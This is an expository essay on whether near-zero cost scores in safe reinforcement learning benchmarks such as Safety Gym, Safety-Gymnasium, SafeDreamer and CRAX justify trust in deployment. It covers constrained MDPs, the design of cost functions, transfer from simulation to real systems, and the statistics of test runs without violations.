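# Whether safe reinforcement learning with near-zero simulated cost can be trusted in deployment

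## What a safety cost is, and the steps from a low score to a safe system

Safe reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning that trains agents by trial and error while trying to keep harmful events rare. At each step in ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent observes part of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, a number that measures progress on the task. The policy is the rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action from what the agent observes. An episode is one run from a starting position to a stopping point. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward per episode.

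Safety is awkward to handle through reward alone. A designer could subtract a penalty every time a robot enters a forbidden area, but would have to guess how large the penalty should be. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei) points out that nobody can check this choice before running the training. The agent learns unsafe behavior if the penalty is too small, and may learn nothing if it is too large. The paper proposes keeping safety separate from reward. A cost function assigns a number to each step, often 1 if something unsafe happened and 0 if not. The cost return is the sum of these numbers over an episode, and the designer sets a cost limit that the average cost return may not exceed. An engineer can interpret a limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode more easily than a penalty of 0.3 reward points.

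### The constrained problem and the multiplier

The standard formal model is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to the next, a distribution of starting states, a reward function, a cost function and a cost limit *d*. The task is to find the policy π that solves

$$\max_{\pi} J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

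$$J_r(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad J_c(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big].$$

Here r and c are the reward and cost at step *t*, and the expectation averages over the randomness in the starting state, the environment's responses and the policy's choices. A discount factor γ below 1 gives later steps less weight. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) defines the problem with discounting, whereas Ray and colleagues evaluate agents on the undiscounted sum over an episode of fixed length. With γ = 0.99, a common setting, an unsafe event at step 500 has a weight of about 0.007 in the discounted sum. Benchmark tables normally show the undiscounted sum, in which a late collision counts as much as an early one.

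A common way to solve the problem uses a Lagrange multiplier, written λ, which works as an adjustable price on cost. The algorithm looks for

$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big).$$

Training updates the policy and the penalty weight λ together. Suppose that the limit is 25 and recent episodes have averaged a cost return of 60. The excess of 35 pushes λ up, and the next policy updates weigh cost more heavily against reward. If the average later drops to 15, λ falls and reward counts for more again. The designer therefore doesn't have to guess the penalty weight, but still has to choose how quickly it adapts. Ji and colleagues report that training oscillates if the multiplier adapts too quickly and takes longer to converge if it adapts too slowly. If the limit is exactly 0, a plain multiplier can never decrease, because cost is never negative and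 so the average can't fall below the limit.

In the basic form of the method, the multiplier is used only during training. The finished network keeps the behavior it learned under the penalty, but nothing in it measures cost or enforces the limit *d*.

### One task in detail

Much of the evidence for near-zero cost comes from Safety Gym, a test suite OpenAI released in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium, which Ji and colleagues later built by reworking and extending it. For example, *SafeDreamer* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2023) reports "nearly zero-cost performance" for a method that plans inside a learned simulator.

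SafetyPointGoal1 is one of the simpler tasks. The robot, called Point, moves on a flat plane and has two controls, one for turning and one for driving forwards or backwards. It must reach a circular goal area. When it arrives, the goal moves to a new random place while the other objects stay where they are, and this repeats until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Goal* documentation, the reward at each step is proportional to how much closer the robot has come to the goal, with a bonus on arrival. The scene also contains eight hazards and one vase, which the simulator places at random in a square three units wide. Hazards are circles on the ground that the robot can drive through without any physical contact, and only the cost signal records this.

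In Ray and colleagues' benchmark, each step with an unsafe interaction has a cost of 1. In Safety-Gymnasium's *Geom* documentation, the cost of a hazard instead grows as the robot nears the center of the circle. A published score is therefore hard to interpret unless the paper states which formula it used. With a fixed cost of 1 per step, a cost return of 25 means that the robot spent 25 of its 1,000 steps inside a hazard.

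In Ji and colleagues' results, PPO, a widely used algorithm that ignores cost, earned a reward of 26.3 on this task with a cost return of 48.2. TRPO-Lagrangian, which adds a multiplier to a related algorithm, earned a reward of 19.0 with a cost return of 22.9. The second policy met the limit of 25 but still accumulated almost 23 units of cost in an average episode, so near-zero cost is a much stronger result than meeting that limit. In this literature, "violation" can mean either a single step with non-zero cost or an expected cost return above the limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's policy committed many step violations but, on the measured average, did not violate the limit.

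### Safety while learning and safety afterwards

OpenAI's 2019 announcement of *Safety Gym* describes a suite for measuring progress towards agents that respect safety constraints while they train, a somewhat different purpose from the one its scores now often serve. Ray and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the finished policy's reward and cost, and the average cost per step over the whole of training. The last measurement matters when a machine learns in the physical world, where early mistakes can cause real collisions.

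When all the training takes place in a simulator, early mistakes damage nothing, so the finished policy's behavior on the real system, the deployment environment, is what matters. An algorithm can do poorly on safety during training and still produce a careful policy, or train cautiously and produce one that copes badly with conditions outside the simulator. A near-zero evaluation score describes how the finished policy behaves in the simulator, and trust in deployment depends on how closely its behavior on the real system matches.

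### Four inferences

Concluding from a near-zero cost score that a system is safe to deploy requires four inferences. Any one of them can be wrong even if the others are right, and different evidence bears on each.

| Inference | From | To | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Average cost in a few test episodes | Expected cost in the same simulator | Number of episodes and training runs; confidence bounds |
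| Rare events | Expected cost | Cost of individual episodes, including the worst | Distribution of episode costs; long runs without a violation; run-time checks |
| Transfer | The simulator | Real dynamics, sensors and situations | Theory of model error; altered simulators; robot trials; comparisons of simulated and real scores; field deployments; run-time checks |
| Meaning | The cost function | Actual harm | Scrutiny of what the cost omits; records of injury and damage in use |

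Some evidence covers several rows at once. A trial on a physical robot removes the need for the transfer inference under the conditions tested. But physical episodes are slow and expensive, so these trials tend to be short, which makes sampling error and rare events harder to rule out than in simulation. Statistical tests on data from the real system have the same trade-off. A shield is a run-time check that blocks, replaces or discourages actions it predicts to be unsafe. It can make a system safer than its policy alone, but it depends on its own predictions and definition of "unsafe".

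A benchmark score is an average over a sample. Ji and colleagues base theirs on ten evaluation runs with several random seeds. A seed fixes the random numbers in a training run, so different seeds produce different policies. A policy that enters a hazard in one episode out of 20, and spends 20 steps there each time, has an expected cost return of 1. But there is about a 60% chance (0.95^10) that it enters no hazard in ten test episodes, which would make its measured cost exactly 0. Inferring expected cost from measured cost is the easiest of the steps to secure, because a laboratory can run thousands of simulated episodes.

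**Rare events.** Even an exactly known average doesn't determine how violations are spread across episodes. A policy meets a limit of 25 if it spends 25 steps in a hazard every episode, but also if it spends 250 steps there in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. A near-zero average restricts how often violations can occur. When each unsafe step costs 1, an episode with any violation costs at least 1, so the share of episodes with a violation cannot exceed the expected cost return. An expected cost return of 0.1 therefore guarantees that at least nine episodes in ten have no violation. This guarantee may still be weak in practice, because a robot that completes 200 episodes a day could have 20 with a violation.

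The CMDP framework can accommodate stricter constraints, and Ray and colleagues mention three from earlier work. A chance constraint limits the probability that an episode's total cost exceeds some threshold. A constraint on conditional value at risk limits the average cost over the worst fraction of outcomes, such as the worst 5%. A state-wise constraint limits the expected cost in every state, so good behavior in one state cannot offset bad behavior in another. Their benchmark constrains only the average cost. A low average also limits the first two quantities. With an expected cost return of 0.1, at most one episode in ten can contain a violation, and the worst 5% of episodes can average at most 2 units of cost. But a low average does not show that a policy meets a stricter limit, such as one violation in 10,000 episodes, and it is weak evidence about states the policy rarely visits.

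**Transfer.** The simulator differs from the real system in more than one way, and the differences call for different remedies. Model error is the difference between the response that a simulator or learned model predicts and the system's actual response. If the real robot is heavier than the simulated one, it needs more distance to stop, so a policy that stops the simulated robot just short of a hazard will let the real one slide into it. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a benchmark that can imitate such errors by disturbing the simulated robot's control inputs, state measurements and inertial properties.

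The robot in SafetyPointGoal1 gets cleaner data than any real sensor would provide. It receives 16 simulated lidar (laser distance) readings for each class of object. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* documentation, the default lidar goes through the objects in the scene and fills in the readings for those within range. Each lidar detects only one class, so the robot never has to tell a vase from a hazard, and a vase cannot hide a hazard behind it. The suite also offers a ray-based lidar that is closer to the physical device but, according to the documentation, makes the tasks significantly harder.

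Distribution shift is any difference between the situations in training and those in deployment. It can occur even when the simulated physics is exact. SafetyPointGoal1 contains no moving obstacles, so a policy trained on it has never encountered a person walking across its path. The random layouts offer some protection, since a policy cannot succeed by memorizing one route. But Ray and colleagues did not divide the layouts into training and test sets, and a standard evaluation draws new scenes from the same distribution as training. A low cost there is evidence that the policy can handle new arrangements of eight hazards in the same square, but it is little evidence that the policy would be safe in a crowded corridor.

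Domain randomization trains a policy across many simulators whose physical parameters are drawn at random. An engineer who does not know how slippery the real floor is might train on hundreds of simulated floors with different friction, hoping that the real one resembles some of them. (Safety-Gymnasium's random layouts differ from this because they move the objects without changing the physics.) *SPiDR* (As, Qu and colleagues, 2025) explains why the technique can still understate the real cost. The usual constraint applies to the average cost over all the simulators. A policy with a cost return of 0 on nine floors and 100 on the tenth averages 10, well within a limit of 25, but it would have a cost return of 100 on a real floor like the tenth. The simulators may also share an error that no setting of their parameters corrects. The paper derives a bound on the gap between simulated and real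 cost, and this bound grows with the mismatch between simulated and real dynamics.

A cost function measures only the events its designer chose to penalize. In SafetyPointGoal1, the vase represents a fragile object, but Safety-Gymnasium attaches no cost to hitting it at this level of difficulty, so a policy could knock it over in every episode and still score 0. The cost also does not reflect severity, since grazing the edge of a hazard and driving through its center both cost 1 per step. More testing in the simulator would not reveal either problem, because the tests use the same cost function as training.

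Ray and colleagues address the critique that constrained learning still needs a person to write the cost function, so it may be "simply moving the alignment problem around instead of solving it". They answer that algorithms can learn cost functions from human data, just as they learn rewards, and that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over between tasks better than a reward would. Low and Kumar (2025) pursue the first idea in *TraCeS*, where they estimate the cost of each step from a small number of safety labels. They argue that costs and limits are in practice unknown or hard to specify, because writing them down requires anticipating every unsafe behavior. Learning the cost reduces the designer's work, but the labels then have to cover the harms that matter, because an evaluation against the learned cost misses whatever the labels missed.

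## How near-zero cost is reached and measured in navigation benchmarks

Experiments in Safety Gym and Safety-Gymnasium usually set the cost limit at 25 per episode, and early constrained algorithms gave up a lot of reward to meet even that. Ray and colleagues averaged results over all 18 constrained Safety Gym tasks and compared them with PPO, which ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian, the version of PPO with a multiplier, had only 2.6% of PPO's excess cost (the cost above the limit), but it earned just 24% of PPO's reward. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) earned 78% of the reward but still had 59% of the excess cost. Moving the limit towards zero worsens this trade-off.

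### Why a limit near zero defeated earlier methods

PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its price on cost after seeing what recent episodes cost. CPO instead solves a small constrained problem at every update. Among policies close to the current one, π_k, it looks for the policy with the highest expected reward that also satisfies

$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big] \le d.$$

The left side is the new policy's predicted discounted cost return. The cost advantage A_c estimates how much more cost an action brings than the current policy's usual behavior. With γ = 0.99, the factor in front of the expectation is 100, so an average error of 0.01 in the estimated advantage shifts the predicted cost return by 1. This shift hardly matters when the limit is 25, but it can decide whether a policy passes the test when the limit is 0.

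In *AutoCost* (2023), He, Zhao and Liu trained both algorithms in Safety Gym at different cost limits. With a limit of 0.5, the average cost fell to about 0.5. With a limit of 0, neither algorithm eliminated violations, even after training had converged. The paper reports that cost oscillates around the limit instead of staying below it. At a limit of 25, low-cost episodes can offset high-cost ones, but at a limit of 0 no episode can offset a violation because cost is never negative.

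The learning signal also weakens as the policy improves. If a cost appears only once the robot is inside a hazard, a policy that enters a hazard once in 50 episodes produces very little data about what it did wrong.

Huang and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods with a cost limit near zero either exceed the limit or meet it but can no longer complete the task. They blame errors in the critic, a network that predicts the future cost return from a given state. The failure to complete the task is understandable, because a plain multiplier never decreases when the limit is 0. Once the penalty is large enough, the agent scores higher by keeping away from everything than by reaching the goal.

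When He and colleagues tried a negative cost limit as a safety margin, CPO came close to zero violations at a limit of −0.1 and reached zero at −1.0, but its reward dropped sharply. No policy can satisfy a negative limit, so CPO uses every update to reduce cost and ignores reward. PPO-Lagrangian behaved much as it had at a limit of 0.

### Planning inside a learned simulator

Huang and colleagues' SafeDreamer extends DreamerV3, a general-purpose algorithm that learns a world model, which is a simulator inside the agent. The world model compresses each camera image into an internal state and predicts the next state from the current one and the chosen action. It also reconstructs the image and predicts the reward from each state. SafeDreamer adds a prediction of cost, so the agent can estimate whether a sequence of actions leads into a hazard without carrying it out.

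One version of SafeDreamer searches for a safe action at every decision, which the authors call online planning:

1. The world model converts the current image into its internal state.
2. The planner draws 500 random sequences of 15 actions. The robot holds each action for four simulator steps, so a sequence covers about 60 steps.
3. The world model plays out each sequence and predicts its rewards and costs. The planner averages the predicted cost per step and multiplies it by the length of an episode.
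4. The planner discards every sequence whose projected cost reaches the limit and ranks the rest by predicted reward. If too few sequences survive, it ranks all of them by lowest predicted cost instead.
5. It calculates the mean and spread of the best sequences, draws new ones around them and repeats the evaluation, for six rounds in total.
6. The robot executes only the first action of a sequence drawn from the final round, and the whole process starts again.

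The projection in step 3 makes the test strict. The limit for camera-based tasks is 2.0 per episode. Spread over 1,000 steps, this allows a 15-action plan a predicted cost of only 0.03 to 0.12, depending on whether each action counts as one step or four. A plan therefore fails if the model predicts one full step in a hazard. The limit is not 0 because the model's cost predictions stay slightly above zero even when the robot is completely safe, so the planner could reject every plan. In tasks with sensor readings instead of images, the cost is computed from the reconstructed readings, which allows a limit of 0.

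When no plan looks safe, the planner's fallback in step 4 is to pick from the least costly ones rather than stop the robot or hand over control.

Online planning also doesn't account for costs beyond its last predicted step. A plan can incur no cost for 15 actions but leave the robot moving too fast to avoid the next hazard. A second online version therefore trains a cost critic to estimate the cost after the plan ends, and subtracts a penalty for this long-term cost when it ranks the surviving plans.

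Evaluating hundreds of plans at every decision is slow, so a third version trains an actor, the policy network, in advance on imagined rollouts, which are short episodes generated by the world model. Each rollout starts from a stored real observation and lasts 15 steps. The actor learns to increase predicted reward while a Lagrange multiplier penalizes predicted cost above the limit. After training, the actor still takes the world model's internal state as input, but it chooses each action directly, without a planner. SafeDreamer's headline result comes from this third version, so it measures learned behavior with no check at run time.

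### What SafeDreamer scored

Huang and colleagues ran their main experiments on five Safety-Gymnasium tasks with camera images as input. The tasks included SafetyPointGoal1, the more crowded SafetyPointGoal2, and SafetyCarGoal1, which gives the first task to a robot with two driven wheels. In SafetyPointPush1, the robot must push a box to a goal, and in SafetyPointButton1, it must press buttons while avoiding moving objects. They trained each agent for 2 million simulator steps and ran every experiment five times. They then averaged undiscounted reward and cost over 10 evaluation episodes of 1,000 steps, a sample that can easily miss a violation that occurs once in 50 episodes.

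The trained actor's cost was 94.3% lower than that of LAMBDA, at a similar reward. LAMBDA is an earlier method that combines a Lagrange multiplier with a world model from the first version of Dreamer. This relative figure combines normalized scores from all five tasks. If LAMBDA had averaged a cost return of 40, for example, SafeDreamer would have averaged about 2.3. LAMBDA ran with its cost limit lowered from 25 to 2.0 so that both methods had the same target. Most of its other settings came from its published implementation, though, and a version tuned for the lower limit might have narrowed the gap.

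The paper plots the costs for the five navigation tasks without listing them. Its appendix gives exact averages for three driving tasks, all with the trained actor:

| Task | What the car should avoid | SafeDreamer's cost return | Comparison method's cost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| MetaDrive | Collisions and leaving the road | 2.2 | 14.1 (PPO with a fixed penalty in the reward) |
| Car-Racing | Skidding wheels | 0.04 | 580.1 (DreamerV3) |
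| FormulaOne | Barriers and track fences | 0.43 | 56.36 (DreamerV3) |

The same method therefore produces very different levels of safety. In MetaDrive, the car reached its destination in all ten test drives but spent an average of 2.2 steps per drive in a collision or off the road. It was trained and tested on the same road, with only the positions of the vehicles varying. In Car-Racing, each step with a skidding wheel costs 1, so an expected cost of 0.04 would mean that at most 4% of episodes contain a skid. SafeDreamer also gave up little reward there, earning 763.1 against DreamerV3's 775.1. In FormulaOne it earned 25.3 against 32.2, about a fifth less.

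Cost scores are hard to interpret without the reward. Huang and colleagues note that the robot starts every Safety-Gymnasium episode in a safe place, so it can trivially avoid cost by standing still. Even so, earlier algorithms needed many updates to reach zero cost, or never reached it on some tasks. SafeDreamer matched the reward of DreamerV3, which has no cost constraint, on SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyPointPush1, so it was not simply standing still. On SafetyPointGoal1, however, lower cost limits brought the cost closer to zero and tended to reduce the reward.

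The cost reduction depended on how well the world model predicted what mattered for safety. Without the part of training that teaches the model to reconstruct images, cost failed to fall on SafetyPointGoal1. A larger internal state reduced cost further on SafetyPointGoal2. Giving rare unsafe steps more weight when training the cost predictor also seemed to help. Each experiment changed only one component, so together they are fairly good evidence that prediction quality drives the result. They also suggest that the method may work less well outside the benchmark, because the world model learned to predict from this simulator's images and physics.

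Accurate prediction was still not enough by itself. As a comparison, the authors ran a planner that used the real simulator in place of a learned model, with the same horizon of 15 actions. It had no cost critic, and it struggled among the moving obstacles of SafetyPointButton1. The authors attribute this to what lay beyond its horizon. (It also evaluated only 150 sequences per round, because planning with the full simulator is slow.)

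### Newer methods and a faster benchmark

Researchers have since used world models with cost predictions beyond these navigation tasks. *VLM-SAFE* (2025) uses DreamerV3 with cost and safety predictors for autonomous driving and learns from recorded data. *SafeDojo* (2026) applies the idea to vision-language-action models, large networks that turn camera images and instructions into robot movements. Its main measure is the safe-success rate, the share of attempts that complete the task safely. On one set of simulated manipulation tasks, SafeDojo's rate was 8.25 percentage points above that of the strongest alternative. Unlike a low cost return, a high safe-success rate can't be achieved by standing still. But the two measures aren't interchangeable, so this result doesn't show whether SafeDojo is safer than SafeDreamer.

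The most useful recent evidence about navigation scores comes from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that rebuilds this kind of test suite to run on graphics processors. It has eight tasks at three levels of difficulty, including versions of the goal and push tasks. On the tasks compared, it simulates 25 to 180 times as many steps per second as Safety-Gymnasium at its peak. The full evaluation takes two weeks on one processor and, by the paper's estimate, would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium. This speed made it possible to train each agent for 500 million steps with ten random seeds, and to evaluate it over 128 episodes instead of ten.

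None of the seven cost-aware methods tested with a cost limit of 25 was best everywhere. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit in 96% of the 24 combinations of task and level, but it had the highest reward among safe methods in only two. P3O, which increases a penalty when the policy violates the limit, had the highest reward in eight and met the limit in 71%. FOCOPS, which restricts how far each update can move the policy while bounding its expected cost, had the highest reward in six and met the limit in 83%. SAC-Lagrangian, tested separately, settled well below its limit of 25, at a cost of 5.4 on the goal task and 0.4 on a task that limits a four-legged robot's speed. The goal task has more and denser hazards than Safety-Gymnasium's, so the 5.4 isn't comparable with published scores there.

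Tomilin and colleagues also found that PPO, which ignores cost, stayed within the cost limit on two of the eight tasks at the easiest level. Low cost on such a task is therefore not evidence that a safety method works. SafeDreamer's comparison with DreamerV3 guards against this problem by showing how much cost an unconstrained agent incurs.

The number of training runs strongly affected the uncertainty of the average results. Every method was trained with 20 seeds on the easiest level, and the uncertainty was then calculated for smaller numbers of seeds. The 95% confidence interval was about ±90% of the mean with two seeds, ±40% with three and ±22% with five. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 did because the first three runs happened to agree. SafeDreamer's five runs per experiment seem reasonable by this standard, but the figures come from other algorithms and tasks,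 so they are only a rough guide.

Learning from images was much harder. On five of the eight tasks, none of the four algorithms tested, including unconstrained PPO, learned a meaningful policy from camera input. On the other three, rewards fell and the constrained methods no longer met the limit reliably. None of the four algorithms uses a world model, as SafeDreamer does, so these results neither contradict SafeDreamer's results with camera images nor show whether its advantage would carry over to CRAX.

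The experiments also stop well short of a cost limit of zero, testing PPO-Lagrangian only at 15, 25 and 35. Lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced reward by more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it. If that pattern continues, removing the last few units of cost would reduce reward the most per unit.

### What the navigation cost counts

Safety Gym has five kinds of object that can produce a cost, as Ray and colleagues describe them:

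| Object | How it behaves in the simulator | What produces a cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A circle on the ground with no physical effect | Entering it |
| Vase | A small block that the robot can move | Touching or moving it |
| Pillar | A rigid, fixed obstacle | Touching it |
| Gremlin | An object that moves around quickly | Touching it |
| Button | A fixed object, sometimes the goal | Pressing the wrong one |

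Whether an object carries a cost depends on the task. SafetyPointGoal1 and SafetyCarGoal1 share a layout, which includes a vase that carries no cost. The code in Safety-Gymnasium's *Task Example* shows that the second level of the goal task has ten hazards and ten vases, and there the vases do carry a cost. In the first level of the push task, according to Safety-Gymnasium, two hazards carry a cost and a pillar carries none. Three of the five tasks behind SafeDreamer's 94.3% therefore contain a solid obstacle that the robot can hit without affecting its score.

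Safety Gym assigns a fixed cost of 1 to every unsafe step. Pressing the wrong button therefore adds the same cost as driving into a moving object, and doing both in one step still adds only 1.

CRAX, like Safety-Gymnasium, makes the cost of entering a round hazard grow with depth, in proportion to max(0, 1 − distance/radius), where distance is measured from the hazard's center. This gives the algorithm more information than a fixed cost per unsafe step, but it changes the meaning of every score except zero. Suppose the largest possible cost per step is 1, and in every episode a robot spends two steps inside a hazard, at 95% of the radius from its center. Its average cost return is 0.1, although every episode contains a violation. With a fixed cost of 1 per unsafe step, an average of 0.1 would mean that at most one episode in ten contained a violation.

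None of these navigation costs depends on the speed or force of an impact. CRAX adds the same cost whether the robot brushes against a solid obstacle or hits it at full speed. In Safety Gym, a robot that hits a pillar carries on as before until the fixed-length episode ends, whereas a real robot might be damaged or might have injured someone. In CRAX's push task, only the robot's own contact with hazards adds cost, and the block it pushes passes through them freely. The cost function would therefore ignore the harm done by a real robot that pushed a cart through a restricted area.

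The cost is also zero for near misses, so a robot that passes a millimeter outside a hazard scores the same as one that stays a meter away. Because reward usually favors the shorter route, training on such a cost can produce a policy with no margin for error. This policy can still have near-zero cost in the benchmark, where sensor readings are exact, but on a physical robot a position error of a few centimeters would be enough to turn its near misses into violations.

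### Changing the cost function changes whether violations reach zero

He and colleagues tested how much the cost function itself contributes to remaining violations. They replaced the training cost and continued to count violations with the original one. Their first alternative charged the robot for any movement that brought it closer to the nearest hazard:

$$c(s_t) = \max\big(\text{dist}(s_{t-1}) - \text{dist}(s_t),\, 0\big),$$

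where dist is the distance to the nearest hazard. With this cost, CPO quickly stopped violating the constraint, but its reward suffered. PPO-Lagrangian ended close to zero violations with a satisfactory reward. A version that also gave credit for moving away failed with both algorithms, because the robot could then offset an approach with a retreat. A third version charged 1 for every step that brought the robot closer, which brought violations to zero or nearly zero but ruined the reward.

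Designing a good cost by hand proved difficult, so the method automates the search. It keeps the benchmark's cost and adds a second one, which a neural network with 41 parameters calculates from the robot's hazard readings. The search starts with 50 random networks. For each network, it trains one agent with CPO and one with PPO-Lagrangian, then measures how often the trained policies violate the original constraint. It keeps the best 10% of the networks, alters them at random to form the next generation, and repeats. Once more than 10% of the candidates reach zero violations, it selects those with the highest reward.

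The search used a single task, in which the Point robot drives to goals among hazards. The winning network was then tested with a limit of 0 and five seeds per task. Both algorithms reached zero violations on the original task and on three new ones, which replaced the hazards with pillars, the goal task with the push task, or both. Both had failed without the added cost, though adding it reduced the reward. The added cost also worked with the two-wheel-drive robot, but with a four-legged one only PPO-Lagrangian succeeded, because CPO never learned the task.

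A map of the network's added cost shows that it works by penalizing the robot for being next to a hazard, which creates a margin around the area that the benchmark penalizes. The algorithms still failed to bring the combined cost down to the limit of 0, but the remaining cost now came from the margin, and violations of the original constraint disappeared. A hand-designed margin, at three times the original size, also eliminated violations, but with much less reward.

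This is good evidence that the design of the training signal can determine whether an algorithm reaches zero violations, because the algorithms, the simulator and the method of counting violations stayed the same. It also suggests a practical remedy, since a policy that keeps its distance from hazards should tolerate small errors better than one that passes right beside them. But the method cannot add safety concerns that the benchmark leaves out, because the search scores every candidate by the original cost and the network receives readings only for objects that already have a cost, which would exclude a vase without one.

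### Comparison as the purpose of the benchmarks

These benchmarks seem to have been designed to compare algorithms, not to certify robots. Ray and colleagues built Safety Gym because researchers were using different environments and evaluation procedures, which made it hard to identify the most promising methods. They describe its contents as "inspired by (though not exact simulations of)" practical safety issues in robotics. OpenAI presented the suite as a standardized way to compare algorithms, and *GUARD* (2023), a later benchmark that builds on it, is also intended for consistent evaluation under controlled conditions.

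A simplified cost function matters less when the benchmark is used to compare algorithms. Every algorithm faces the same hazards and the same vase that adds no cost when hit, so a method that achieves more reward at a lower cost probably handles constraints better. Ray and colleagues also left the choice of cost limit to the system's designer. In their view, a safety requirement generally has a saturation point, beyond which lowering the cost no longer makes the system meaningfully safer. The benchmark doesn't establish whether a cost of 2, or 0.04, is safe enough for a particular machine.

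SafeDreamer's comparison with LAMBDA is useful for ranking the two methods, and it is a good reason to try SafeDreamer first when building a constrained robot. The phrase "nearly zero-cost" describes an absolute level of cost, which is a stronger claim than a ranking. Even rankings need some caution, because they can change with general training settings. Tomilin and colleagues lowered one such setting, the limit on how far PPO can change its policy in one update, from 0.3 to 0.1. The reward of three methods on the push task then rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and all three overtook FOCOPS, which had been ahead of them.

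## What a run of violation-free episodes proves

Suppose a trained policy completes ten test episodes without an unsafe step. This result limits how often the policy can plausibly enter a hazard in later episodes. An episode counts as a violation if any step has a non-zero cost; let *p* be the probability of a violation. If the episodes are independent and *p* is constant, the probability of *n* clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)^n. Ten clean episodes are strong evidence against a violation rate as high as 0.5, which would produce such a run only about once in 1,000 attempts, but they barely count against a rate of 0.1, which would produce one 35% of the time.

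By convention, the 95% upper limit is the rate at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

$$(1-p_u)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p_u = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is close to −3. Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive the exact formula for small medical trials in which no patient had a particular side effect. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend 3/n to surgeons who read reports of operations without complications, if n is above 30.

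| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the violation probability |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| About 3,000 | 0.1% |

Ten clean episodes are therefore compatible with a policy that commits a violation in one episode out of four. Without further assumptions, fifty do not establish that the policy meets the usual limit of 25 on average cost return. If 5.8% of episodes contained a violation and the robot spent all 1,000 steps of those episodes in a hazard, its expected cost return would be 58. Such a policy is unlikely given what engineers know about the robot, but the 50 episodes alone do not rule it out.

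A single violation raises the limit to 39% for ten episodes and 9.1% for 50. Supporting a claim that the violation rate is below 1 in 1,000 then takes about 4,700 episodes instead of 3,000.

The upper limit is not an estimate of the violation rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) warns that using such limits in later predictions or decisions can backfire. An engineer who took the 26% upper limit as the violation rate of a policy with ten clean episodes would judge it less safe than a policy with 200 violations in 1,000 episodes. The paper recommends a Bayesian calculation, starting from a prior distribution that contains all the available information, such as the record of earlier policies from the same algorithm. With little data, the choice of prior matters a lot. After ten clean episodes, two standard priors meant to express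 ignorance (the uniform and the Jeffreys prior) give expected violation rates of 8.3% and 4.5%. The upper limit needs no prior, which is an advantage when outsiders must check a safety claim.

### Five training runs of ten episodes

SafeDreamer evaluates five training runs for ten episodes each, 50 in total. Each run produces a different network with its own violation rate, but the formula assumes a single rate. If all 50 episodes were free of violations, the limit of 5.8% would therefore apply to the average rate of the five networks. Four of them could have no violations while the fifth committed one in every four episodes on average, since the fifth would still have a 5.6% chance of ten clean episodes. A robot runs only one network, and ten clean episodes from that network give a limit of 26%.

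A claim that the training method reliably produces safe policies rests on a sample of five networks. Even if unlimited testing showed that all five were free of violations, up to 45% of training runs could still produce an unsafe policy.

Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't enlarge the sample either. Ten episodes contain 10,000 steps, but the steps within an episode are far from independent, because they share one layout and each follows from the one before.

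A team that trains five networks and deploys the one with the best record may also overestimate that network's safety. If every network commits a violation in 10% of episodes and each is tested on ten episodes, there is an 88% chance that at least one will have a clean record. The team would need to test the chosen network again on new episodes.

### What an average hides

A robot with an expected cost return of 0.5 might clip a hazard for one step in every second episode, or it might drive cleanly in 99 episodes out of 100 and spend 50 steps in a hazard in the remaining one. In the second case, a ten-episode test has a 90% chance of recording a cost of 0. Otherwise the measured average is at least 5, so the test can never give a result near the true value.

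Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst episodes, separates the two robots. For an episode cost C and a worst fraction α, it equals

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{\eta}\Big\{\eta + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(C-\eta,\,0)\big]\Big\}.$$

η is the threshold for the worst episodes, and a training algorithm can adjust it together with the policy. CVaR over the worst 5% of episodes is 1 for the first robot and 10 for the second. A limit on value at risk, the 95th percentile of cost, would wrongly favor the second robot, whose value at risk is 0 compared with 1 for the first.

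The worst outcomes are hard to estimate because each batch contains so few of them. In a batch of 50 episodes, the worst 1% is half an episode. *SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) adds that the policy keeps changing during training, so the algorithm has to estimate rare events from a distribution that shifts with every update.

Almost-sure constraints are stricter, since the cost of an episode must stay within the limit with probability 1. Sauté and Simmer, two methods that aim to satisfy them, add the remaining cost budget to the agent's state so that the agent can become more careful as the budget runs out. With a limit of 25, a robot could still spend 25 steps in a hazard in every episode without violating the constraint.

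Xiong, Du and Huang (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints*, accept only policies that have zero probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This requires the agent to avoid some states that look harmless. For example, a robot moving too fast to stop before a hazard hasn't yet incurred a cost, but no action can reliably keep it out of the hazard. Their algorithm works backwards from the states it estimates to be unsafe, marks every state in which all actions risk leading to one, and chooses among the actions that avoid the marked states. It initially treats every state as safe, so it commits violations while it learns. They prove that total violation grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of steps, so the average per step shrinks towards zero. The bound also grows with the number of distinct states, so it is of little use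 for a robot that navigates by camera.

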